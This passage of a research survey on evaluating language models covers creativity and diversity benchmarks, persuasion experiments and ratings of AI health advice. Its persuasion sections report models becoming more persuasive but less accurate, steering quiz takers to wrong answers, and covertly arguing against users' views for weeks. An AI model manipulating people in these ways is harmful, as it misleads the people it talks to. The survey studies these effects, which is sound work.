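Three words form three pairs. If the distances within those pairs are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.8 and the score is 80. Seven words form 21 pairs. Average human scores vary between samples, from 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* to 80.86 among the 26,585 people in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

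### Have the scores gone up?

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave both tests to 14 models in early 2025. On the Divergent Association Task, the models' average was at the 60th percentile of human scores. Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 reached the 82nd percentile, while a small DeepSeek model reached only the 23rd. On the Alternative Uses Task, every model beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores. The study found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months.

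The 0.28% is probably a poor measure of individual ideas. Most models have 56 responses in the results, which matches four lists of uses for each of 14 objects, so each "response" appears to be a whole list. Averaging dozens of ideas hides the best ones. People usually give shorter lists, whose averages vary more, so more of their lists get extreme scores.

The two tests also gave conflicting results about which models were creative. GPT-4o came first of the 14 models on the Alternative Uses Task but scored at the 43rd percentile of human scores on the Divergent Association Task.

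The finding of no progress is based on comparisons with GPT-4's results from 2023. On the Divergent Association Task, GPT-4 scored 84.6 in an earlier study, and GPT-4o scored 77.3 in the new one. On the Alternative Uses Task, however, originality rose from 3.22 to 3.67. The rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but the earlier average covered only five objects, so a real improvement could easily have gone undetected.

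The fall on the Divergent Association Task could come entirely from differences in how researchers gave the test. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, also tested GPT-4o and got 84.5, about 7 points more than Haase and colleagues got and almost exactly GPT-4's old score. Schapiro's team used different instructions, which didn't forbid technical words, and made the model's word choices more random. *CreativityPrism* (2025) warns that prompts for this test differ slightly between studies, and small changes can matter a lot. When Haase and colleagues named the test in the prompt, Claude 3.5 rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th.

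It is safer to compare models within one study. Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models in the same way, and OpenAI's main models scored as follows, from oldest to newest:

| Model | Divergent Association score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 |

Scores dipped after GPT-4 Turbo and then rose again. A study that ended in early 2025 would have shown the dip but not the later rise.

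Judging by the newer results, the best models may have overtaken even very creative people on this test. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models beat the human average, but none matched the average of the more creative half of people, let alone that of the top tenth. Schapiro and colleagues cite a human sample with a mean of 78.4 and a standard deviation of 6.4. If those scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages about 83.5 and the top tenth about 89.6. GPT-5.4 scored above both, though the people and the models took the test in separate studies. A September 2026 review by Huang, Liu and Yang, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, still qualifies the models' advantage by noting that top-scoring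 people remain ahead.

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether bigger models score higher on the Divergent Association Task. They gave the task 700 times to each of 35 models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores rose by about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, but a curve that flattened out fitted the data better than a straight line.

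A ceiling effect would also produce this flattening. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun farthest, on average, from those already chosen. It scored 94.1 on an average of three different embeddings. GPT-5.4's score of 91.7 is based on the standard embeddings alone, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but scores probably can't rise much further.

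Zhuo and colleagues found a similar curve when models wrote film synopses, scored by the average distance between the words. But the prompts gave the titles and release years of 250 real films. A larger model is more likely to have memorized the actual plots, so its synopses may be recalled rather than invented.

### Do the tests measure creativity in machines?

A program that picks distant words from a dictionary scores more than 15 points higher than the average person, though it isn't creative in any ordinary sense. The test relies on the assumption that people get high scores by making unusual connections between ideas. A language model might do that, or it might have memorised a list of words that scores well.

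Even in people, creativity test scores are only weakly linked to creative work. Scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Task. Alternative Uses scores correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with people's own reports of their creative achievements, so they explain about 3% to 5% of the differences in those reports.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, object that the test rewards novelty and ignores whether the words are appropriate. Their version adds a cue word that every answer must relate to. Smaller model families often scored highest for creativity on this version, while more advanced ones chose words that fitted the cue better but were less varied.

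Schapiro and colleagues checked whether a model's creativity test scores predict its results on writing benchmarks. Because a strong model may do well on everything, they also checked whether the test measures anything beyond general ability. They predicted each model's writing score from its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, and then checked whether the creativity test correlated with the part of the writing score that MMLU-Pro did not predict.

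The table shows both correlations for the Divergent Association Task and for the Remote Associates Test, which does have an answer key. Each Remote Associates question gives three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and asks for the one word that goes with all of them ("cheese").

| Writing benchmark | Divergent Association | Same, beyond general ability | Remote Associates | Same, beyond general ability |
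|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Mazur's story board | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The Remote Associates Test seems to measure mostly general ability, while the Divergent Association Task adds some information of its own. That second result is fragile because it relies on averaging three embeddings. With the standard embedding alone, only the link to Mazur's board remained statistically significant after controlling for general ability. AI graders also score two of the three benchmarks, so the Divergent Association Task may partly predict what those graders favor. Nakajima and colleagues' version of the task, which adds a cue word, didn't predict writing scores.

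Arena's creative-writing ratings have a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, which leaves little for a creativity test to explain. Schapiro and colleagues proved that the correlation beyond general ability can't exceed

v × √(1 − R²) + |R| × √(1 − v²)

where v is the test's correlation with the benchmark and R is the benchmark's correlation with general ability. For a test that predicted Arena's ratings perfectly, v would be 1 and the limit would be √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49.

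### Training models on a word game

If association is part of creativity, practising it might help. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three small Qwen models on a simplified form of Codenames. One player sees a board of words, some of them secret targets, and gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to the targets and away from the rest. "Platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage", for example. The game turns association into a verifiable task, because a program can work out the reward:

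reward = share of targets guessed − share of other words guessed − share of guesses not on the board

With four targets and four other words, a partner who guesses three targets and one wrong word scores 0.75 − 0.25 − 0 = 0.5.

The largest of the three models, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly on 8 of 10 creativity benchmarks and got slightly worse at reasoning. The two smaller models improved at reasoning but became less creative. When a model gave clues, its partner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a clue succeeded only if Gemini made the same connection. This rewards links that another language model is likely to make, which may differ from the surprising links that readers value.

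### Why one good story is not enough

Suppose a model uses the same plot for half its stories and a new one for each of the others. A judge who reads only one story can't detect the repetition. But if two users each ask for a story, there is a 25% chance that both get the repeated plot, and among a hundred users about fifty will get it. Arenas and reading panels usually compare one text from each model, so a model that keeps retelling one excellent story could win every time. EQ-Bench collects three answers to each prompt, but its grader doesn't compare them for repetition.

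The word lists from the Divergent Association Task show the same problem on a small scale. Schapiro and colleagues asked each model for ten words 40 times, which allows up to 400 different words:

| Model | Average score | Different words used | Most repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 | 98 | quasar (39 of 40 lists) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6 | 131 | justice (40) |
| Command R+ | 87.7 | 351 | galaxy (7) |
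| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.1 | 13 | basket (40) |

Llama 3.2 3B scored above the human average even though it gave almost the same list every time. The most common word in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' human sample, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of lists.

Millions of people use the same few models, so a model's answers have to be compared with those of many people rather than one person, who would probably also repeat some words if asked 40 times. Haase and colleagues review research that found stories written with ChatGPT's help were more alike than stories people wrote alone.

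Some benchmarks measure variety directly by collecting several answers to each prompt. NoveltyBench (2025) uses prompts such as a request for a riddle and gives credit for an answer only if it differs in substance from the earlier ones. If a model tells the same riddle eight times in different words and two other riddles once each, it has given three distinct answers. The score also depends on quality, so a model can't score well with ten different but bad riddles. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses embeddings to measure the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question. This is easier to automate, but two answers can use similar words and still make different points.

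More capable models tend to do worse on diversity benchmarks. Schapiro and colleagues found that the variety of responses to the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts correlated at −0.59 with MMLU-Pro scores. NoveltyBench scores fell from 4.63 for the smallest Gemma 2 model to 3.77 for the largest, and from 3.76 to 3.39 in the Llama 3.1 family. Scores for story quality could therefore rise while the stories became less varied.

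None of the creativity tests significantly predicted variety, not even the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words that differ from one another. Its correlation with NoveltyBench was 0.06. With only 27 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.43, so a moderate link is possible.

Different models can also give similar answers, which we can measure only by comparing models with each other. Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. *Artificial Hivemind* found similar overlap between models from different companies. A writer who asks three chatbots for one idea each may therefore get fewer than three different ideas. Similar answers also keep the models' ratings close together.

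### Overlap with existing text

Novelty can also mean that a text differs from what people have already written. The Creativity Index estimates how much of a text someone could piece together from passages on the web. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It splits each text into overlapping four-word sequences and calculates the share missing from the Pile, a large collection of text from 2020. A seven-word sentence contains four such sequences, so if three are missing, its novelty is 0.75.

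Random words would score close to 1 for novelty, so Wang and colleagues multiply novelty by quality. A text with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with 0.6 for both scores 0.36. But counting word sequences doesn't measure whether an idea is new, so a familiar plot in new wording counts as novel. The date of the collection also matters, because a phrase that AI models have made popular since 2020 may still count as new.

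Whether AI writing seems to be getting more or less original can depend on what it is compared with. Wang and colleagues point out that studies comparing AI text with the web have found that larger models produce more novel text, while studies comparing a model's answers with each other have found less variety. Both can be true if a model produces a phrase that doesn't appear on the web and then uses it in every story. Reports of a trend in originality should therefore state the comparison used.

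### Gwern's proposed tests

Gwern Branwen, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, argues that AI companies have neglected variety because the usual benchmarks score each answer in isolation. The essay blames them for rewarding mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few favourite outputs, and proposes more than twenty automatic tests. They include:

- **Telephone game.** A model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before it writes the same story twice in a row.
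- **Quilting.** A model picks some fragments from a shuffled set and builds a story from them. A model that picks the same fragments each time scores badly.
- **Shaggy dog stories.** A model writes a story with no point, and other models try to state its moral. If they agree, the writer has slipped in a tidy lesson after all.
- **Fermi problems.** A model estimates something like the number of piano tuners in Chicago in as many ways as it can. The scorer discards answers that are wildly wrong and measures the variety of the rest.

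The Fermi test is especially useful because it has a rough answer key, which stops a model from scoring well with nonsense. The other tests need a quality check, since a model that drifts into gibberish could last a long time in the telephone game. Branwen wrote that hardly any benchmark meaningfully tested creativity or variety. NoveltyBench and *Artificial Hivemind* have since filled part of that gap, though neither tests whole stories.

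### Why training makes models repeat themselves

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Preference training can narrow a model's output even when people like variety, because it rewards each answer separately. In the standard theory, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

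old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how closely the model has to stick to its old behaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two plots, and people like one slightly more, so that its reward is 0.3 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds become e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, and the model now uses the favoured plot 95% of the time. A slight preference among readers has almost eliminated the other plot.

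Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-trained versions on the Divergent Association Task:

| Model | Different words, base | Different words, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 341 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 331 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 351 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 159 | 99 |

All five models lost variety, and the average fell from 296 words to 97. The average test score rose from 77.4 to 81.4 even though the models became much more repetitive. The comparison covers all the training between the two versions, including training on example answers, so it can't show how much of the loss came from preference training. The prompts also differed slightly, because base models need the task framed as a text to complete.

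### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. This made GPT-4 repeat itself less and score higher in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' tests, but GPT-5.4 still included "quasar" in all 40 lists at the highest setting Schapiro and colleagues tried. Training may have made some words so probable that extra randomness hardly matters, or the setting may not have taken effect, since providers can cap or ignore it.

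Asking models to be creative also raises their scores. Haase and colleagues found that models averaged the 71st percentile on the Alternative Uses Task when asked for creative uses and the 63rd when asked for practical ones. But a higher average doesn't mean the answers are more varied. To get more variety, Branwen suggests a more direct method, which is to summarise each story in a line and tell the model to write something unlike all of them.

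Developers can also change how they train models. Deshpande and colleagues describe a method that rewards novelty, diversity and surprise alongside human judgements of creativity. They also describe an attempt to train models on the Divergent Association Task itself, which helped only under certain conditions. Companies can fix a narrow style when they decide it matters. Branwen gives the example of the music service Suno, whose lyrics were monotonous until it brought in a model trained to write better ones.

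Wang and colleagues tested various methods for making models more creative and found that most increased novelty but did not consistently improve the quality of the most unusual material. For open-ended writing, they measured quality with a reward model. If reward models prefer familiar writing, as Branwen's criticism of preference training suggests, some of the unusual texts may have deserved higher scores.

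## Measuring persuasion by changes in people's opinions

Creativity tests measure something people assume goes along with good writing. Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by asking people for their opinions before and after they read or hear an argument.

### How the experiments work

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement about, say, housing policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to a persuasive message or conversation or to a control group, which gets no message or chats with an AI about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and some studies ask a third time weeks or months later. The effect is

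effect = average change in the persuaded group − average change in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 45. People who talked to the model end at 57, and the control group ends at 48. The effect is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. Without a control group, researchers would attribute all 12 points to the model, although 3 of them came from something else, such as the week's news.

Some studies instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, also in percentage points, and this number can be much larger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one conversation moved people by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its length. On one of the questions behind that average, the conversation changed the share of people on the AI's side by 21 percentage points,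 because many people switched sides.

Comparing two models takes far more people than showing that one model persuades people. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for their starting opinions. With the same 5% test and 80% power as before, detecting a 1.6-point gap between two models takes about 1,400 people per model (2 × 2.8² × 15² / 1.6²).

### Bigger models and single messages

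Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They collected 720 short messages by 24 models on ten American policy issues and ran an experiment with 25,982 people. A model of average size moved readers' opinions by 5.8 points, and each doubling in size added about 0.9 points, whether from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters or from 100 billion to 200 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

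Diminishing returns of this kind don't have to stop progress. If developers doubled the size of their models every year, persuasiveness would still rise by 0.9 points a year. A better reason to expect a plateau is that larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they made fewer basic mistakes. The researchers scored each message on whether it was coherent, on topic and on the right side of the issue. After they adjusted for this score, size no longer had a significant effect, and the leading models already had perfect scores.

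### Conversations and what makes them persuasive

Conversations leave more room for improvement than single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The study also separated several possible sources of persuasiveness:

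| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The reward model was trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn, it selected one of at least 12 candidate replies. This made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

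The gain from computing power was clear among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 is probably much larger than GPT-4o, but it shifted people's opinions by 10.5 points, compared with 11.8 for the March version of GPT-4o.

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o matters most for tracking progress. The versions are probably the same size and came out less than eight months apart, but their results differed by more than the 3.19 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. As with fine-tuning for fiction, a developer can change the result quickly without building a larger model, and a later version could just as easily lose the gain.

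### Comparisons with human persuaders

Early comparisons mostly found that messages by AI and by people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined such studies and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

A 2025 study of debates by Salvi and colleagues is often cited as the first clear win for AI. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), it involved 900 people, and GPT-4 had a "success rate" of 64.4% when given personal information about its opponent. The odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human without that information. These figures appear to express the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. If so, 64.4% is not the share of people who changed their minds. The comparison also varies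 both the persuader and the access to personal information, though the much larger 2025 experiment found that personal information added less than half a point.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set a much harder test. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Forty-three later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

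| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Much of the AI models' lead came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the persuasive effect.

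Arena's style control tries to remove the effect of length. In a conversation meant to persuade, length is part of how models succeed, so removing its effect would understate their influence. But to find out whether models are getting better at arguing, rather than just saying more, researchers also need to test them at a fixed length and speed.

### Are newer models more persuasive?

Results from different studies can't simply be plotted as one curve, partly because some opinions have little room to move. A person who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points (a ceiling effect). In the 2025 experiment, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. Established political loyalties are harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes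 with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

People may also become harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that warnings about AI reduced its persuasive effect by 48%. If the public grew more wary, the same model would score lower each year, and a better model might appear no better. A yearly study therefore has to retest an old model on the same issues as a baseline.

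The nearest thing to such a study is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested four models in August 2025 and four in November. Grok 4 took part in both rounds. The table shows how far each model changed the share of people on its side of a debate about the minimum wage, in percentage points:

| Company | August model | November model | Lead over Grok 4, August | Lead over Grok 4, November |
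|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | Gemini 3: 13.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | GPT-5: 14.5 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | Grok 4: 10.7 | – | – |

The raw effects show little progress, and Google's newer model seems worse than its older one. Relative to Grok 4, all three companies improved, as they did on immigration, the study's other issue. But their leads over Grok grew by between 1.5 and 4.8 points, with standard errors of roughly 2.5, and all of these changes depend on the same two results for Grok. The design also changed. In August every chatbot argued against raising the minimum wage, while in November each argued against whatever the participant already believed.

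The prompt can matter more than the model's generation. Across both issues in November, GPT-5 shifted 20.4% of people when the prompt just told it to persuade and 11.0% when the prompt told it to use information. The information prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive. A benchmark that used only one of these prompts could therefore rank either model first, depending on which prompt it used.

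The rise is clearer over a longer period. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT was more persuasive than its predecessor, GPT-3. An earlier study had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, but in a similar setting, Chen and colleagues' models from 2025 beat campaign advertisements. Their average effect on immigration was 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. AI has also gone from matching ordinary writers to beating elite debaters, although some of that gain comes from replacing single messages with long conversations.

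Chatbots have therefore become more persuasive in conversation since the first ones, and probably became more so during 2025. The recent rate of change is unknown, because no study has repeated the same test across several generations of models. The persuasiveness of single messages may have levelled off by 2024, but that conclusion is based on models that are now old.

### Effects outside a paid survey

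Participants in these experiments get paid to discuss a topic the researcher has chosen. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, people in another group each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

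The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Part of the reason is that the topic never came up for 40% of people in the first group. Among those who saw the chatbot argue its side because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still just 0.068. The researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained, so a company willing to annoy its users could probably achieve more. Still, if people rarely have this kind of open conversation with a model, it can become much more persuasive in surveys without gaining much influence.

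Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. Lasting effects are what matter in an election, but they are a poor basis for comparing models. If only 14% of every effect remains, the gaps between models also shrink to 14% of their original size, and detecting them takes about fifty times as many people.

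Changing an opinion may not lead to action either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. In the second experiment, arguments based on information about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

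### Persuading people and advising them well

A good adviser moves people towards the truth, but opinion experiments give the same credit for moving them away from it. In the 2025 experiment, an AI grader checked 466,769 claims that the models had made and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

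- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- When the prompt told the March version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.
- The reward model made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points.

False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes more claims in a conversation gets more of them wrong. People in the study with debaters hardly noticed the false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

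Questions with known answers let researchers separate persuasion from good advice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, often cited under Schoenegger's name, from an earlier version) reports a quiz experiment with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

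| Persuader | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did, both when arguing for right answers and when arguing for wrong ones. Its lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question, mainly because people grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. Averaged over both cases, people who dealt with Claude got about 69% of answers right, slightly fewer than people who had no help.

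## Rating health advice, counselling and empathy

Clinicians' ratings, patients' ratings, rubric scores and outcomes measure different aspects of health advice, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. If someone with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do, a physician might rate the reply as accurate while the person finds it cold. The reply might earn rubric points for recommending an ambulance, but the person may still not call one.

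### Forum questions and volunteer physicians

The best-known comparison dates from ChatGPT's first weeks. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took a random sample of 195 questions that physicians had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and three clinicians compared each pair of replies without knowing who had written them.

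The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. On five-point scales, ChatGPT averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the physicians.

ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% for the longer half of the physicians' replies and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. Even that quarter included replies of little more than 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168, so these figures can't show whether raters would have preferred ChatGPT at equal length.

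The physicians were also answering strangers for free, without medical records and without knowing that anyone would grade them. Their replies show what people get from a free forum, but probably not the best answers physicians can write. The raters were co-authors on the paper, and they didn't check accuracy separately.

Clinicians sometimes preferred the shorter reply. One person asked about a cough that had lasted three or four weeks. The physician suggested a decongestant and said that a cough that got worse at night could be mild asthma, which might justify trying an inhaler. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and seeing a health care provider. Only one of the three clinicians who rated the replies preferred ChatGPT's.

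Repeating the comparison with newer models reveals little about progress, because the forum replies are too easy to beat. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies in ten areas, including empathy and recognising uncertainty. In nine of them, at least 45% of the ratings for physicians' Reddit replies were unfavourable, while more than 90% of those for Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable, which leaves an even better model little room to score higher.

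Physicians have outperformed AI in some comparisons. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that they gave better answers than ChatGPT to real questions about medicines, although ChatGPT's answers were longer (a median of 186 words against 77). But the evaluators recognised at least 98.6% of ChatGPT's answers as AI-written, so a dislike of AI may have affected their ratings.

### Empathy ratings from clinicians and patients

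*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 studies that compared GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with health professionals. The chatbots' replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy (interval 0.54 to 1.20), so a chatbot's reply would be rated above a professional's about 73% of the time. A later meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies of replies written with AI involvement and found an advantage of 1.02.

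The individual results range from −0.99 to 2.08, with Ayers and colleagues' 1.91 near the top. Professionals answered their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. One found an advantage for AI of 0.48, and the other, in dermatology, found a disadvantage of 0.99. The only study with a validated empathy questionnaire found an advantage for AI of 0.15, but it covered just four patient emails.

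The raters in these studies were clinicians, students, patients or members of the public, and none of them had asked the questions themselves. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used 100 real questions from a German website, and both patients and specialists found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic than those of the website's own experts. In a study of lupus, patients who read the answers in English rated ChatGPT's answers 1.32 points higher than those of rheumatologists on a scale from 0 to 10, but other rheumatologists rated them only 0.13 points higher. In Chinese, the gap was 0.18 points among patients and 0.48 among rheumatologists.

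In the review, GPT-4 had a larger advantage (1.03) than GPT-3.5 (0.51), but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16) and depends heavily on the dermatology study, which tested GPT-3.5. The simple average of the other three GPT-3.5 results is 0.95. An oncology study in the review is better evidence of progress between generations of models, because it gave both models the same questions and GPT-4 scored higher for empathy.

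A model can seem empathetic without being clinically competent. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 models and eight human experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models were rated higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54). Yet on objective measures of clinical competence, the strongest specialised medical model was 37 percentage points behind the experts. Ratings of diagnostic rigour are therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the diagnosis is right.

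### Therapists in competition, and the effect of an AI label

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT against stronger opponents. The researchers asked 13 professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, to reply to short scenes from couple therapy, and told them they were competing against ChatGPT. The professionals had a month and no length limit. For each of 18 scenes, other professionals in the group picked the best human reply, and the researchers picked the best of several GPT-4 replies. A panel of 830 American adults then rated the replies on five statements, such as whether the reply was caring, for a total score between 5 and 35.

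ChatGPT's average rating was 27.7 and the therapists' was 26.1. Hatch and colleagues call this a large effect, with a standardised difference of 1.63, but a gap of 1.6 points is only about 5% of the scale. The standardised figure implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. Elsewhere the paper gives standard deviations of about 3.1, which would make the standardised difference about 0.5. ChatGPT would then get the higher rating in about 64% of random pairs, rather than the 88% implied by a difference of 1.63. Its replies were also nearly twice as long as the therapists'.

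The panel also guessed who had written each reply. People gave an average rating of 29.5 to replies they attributed to a therapist and 23.8 to those they attributed to ChatGPT. When they guessed correctly, the therapists' replies averaged 28.8 and ChatGPT's averaged 25.5. This doesn't prove that believing a reply came from AI lowered its rating, because people may have guessed ChatGPT when they disliked a reply.

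Randomly assigned labels avoid this problem, as they did for fiction. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions and asked 1,454 members of the public to imagine being the patient. Each person rated one reply, labelled truthfully or falsely as the work of a physician or a chatbot. The average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

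| Actual author | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
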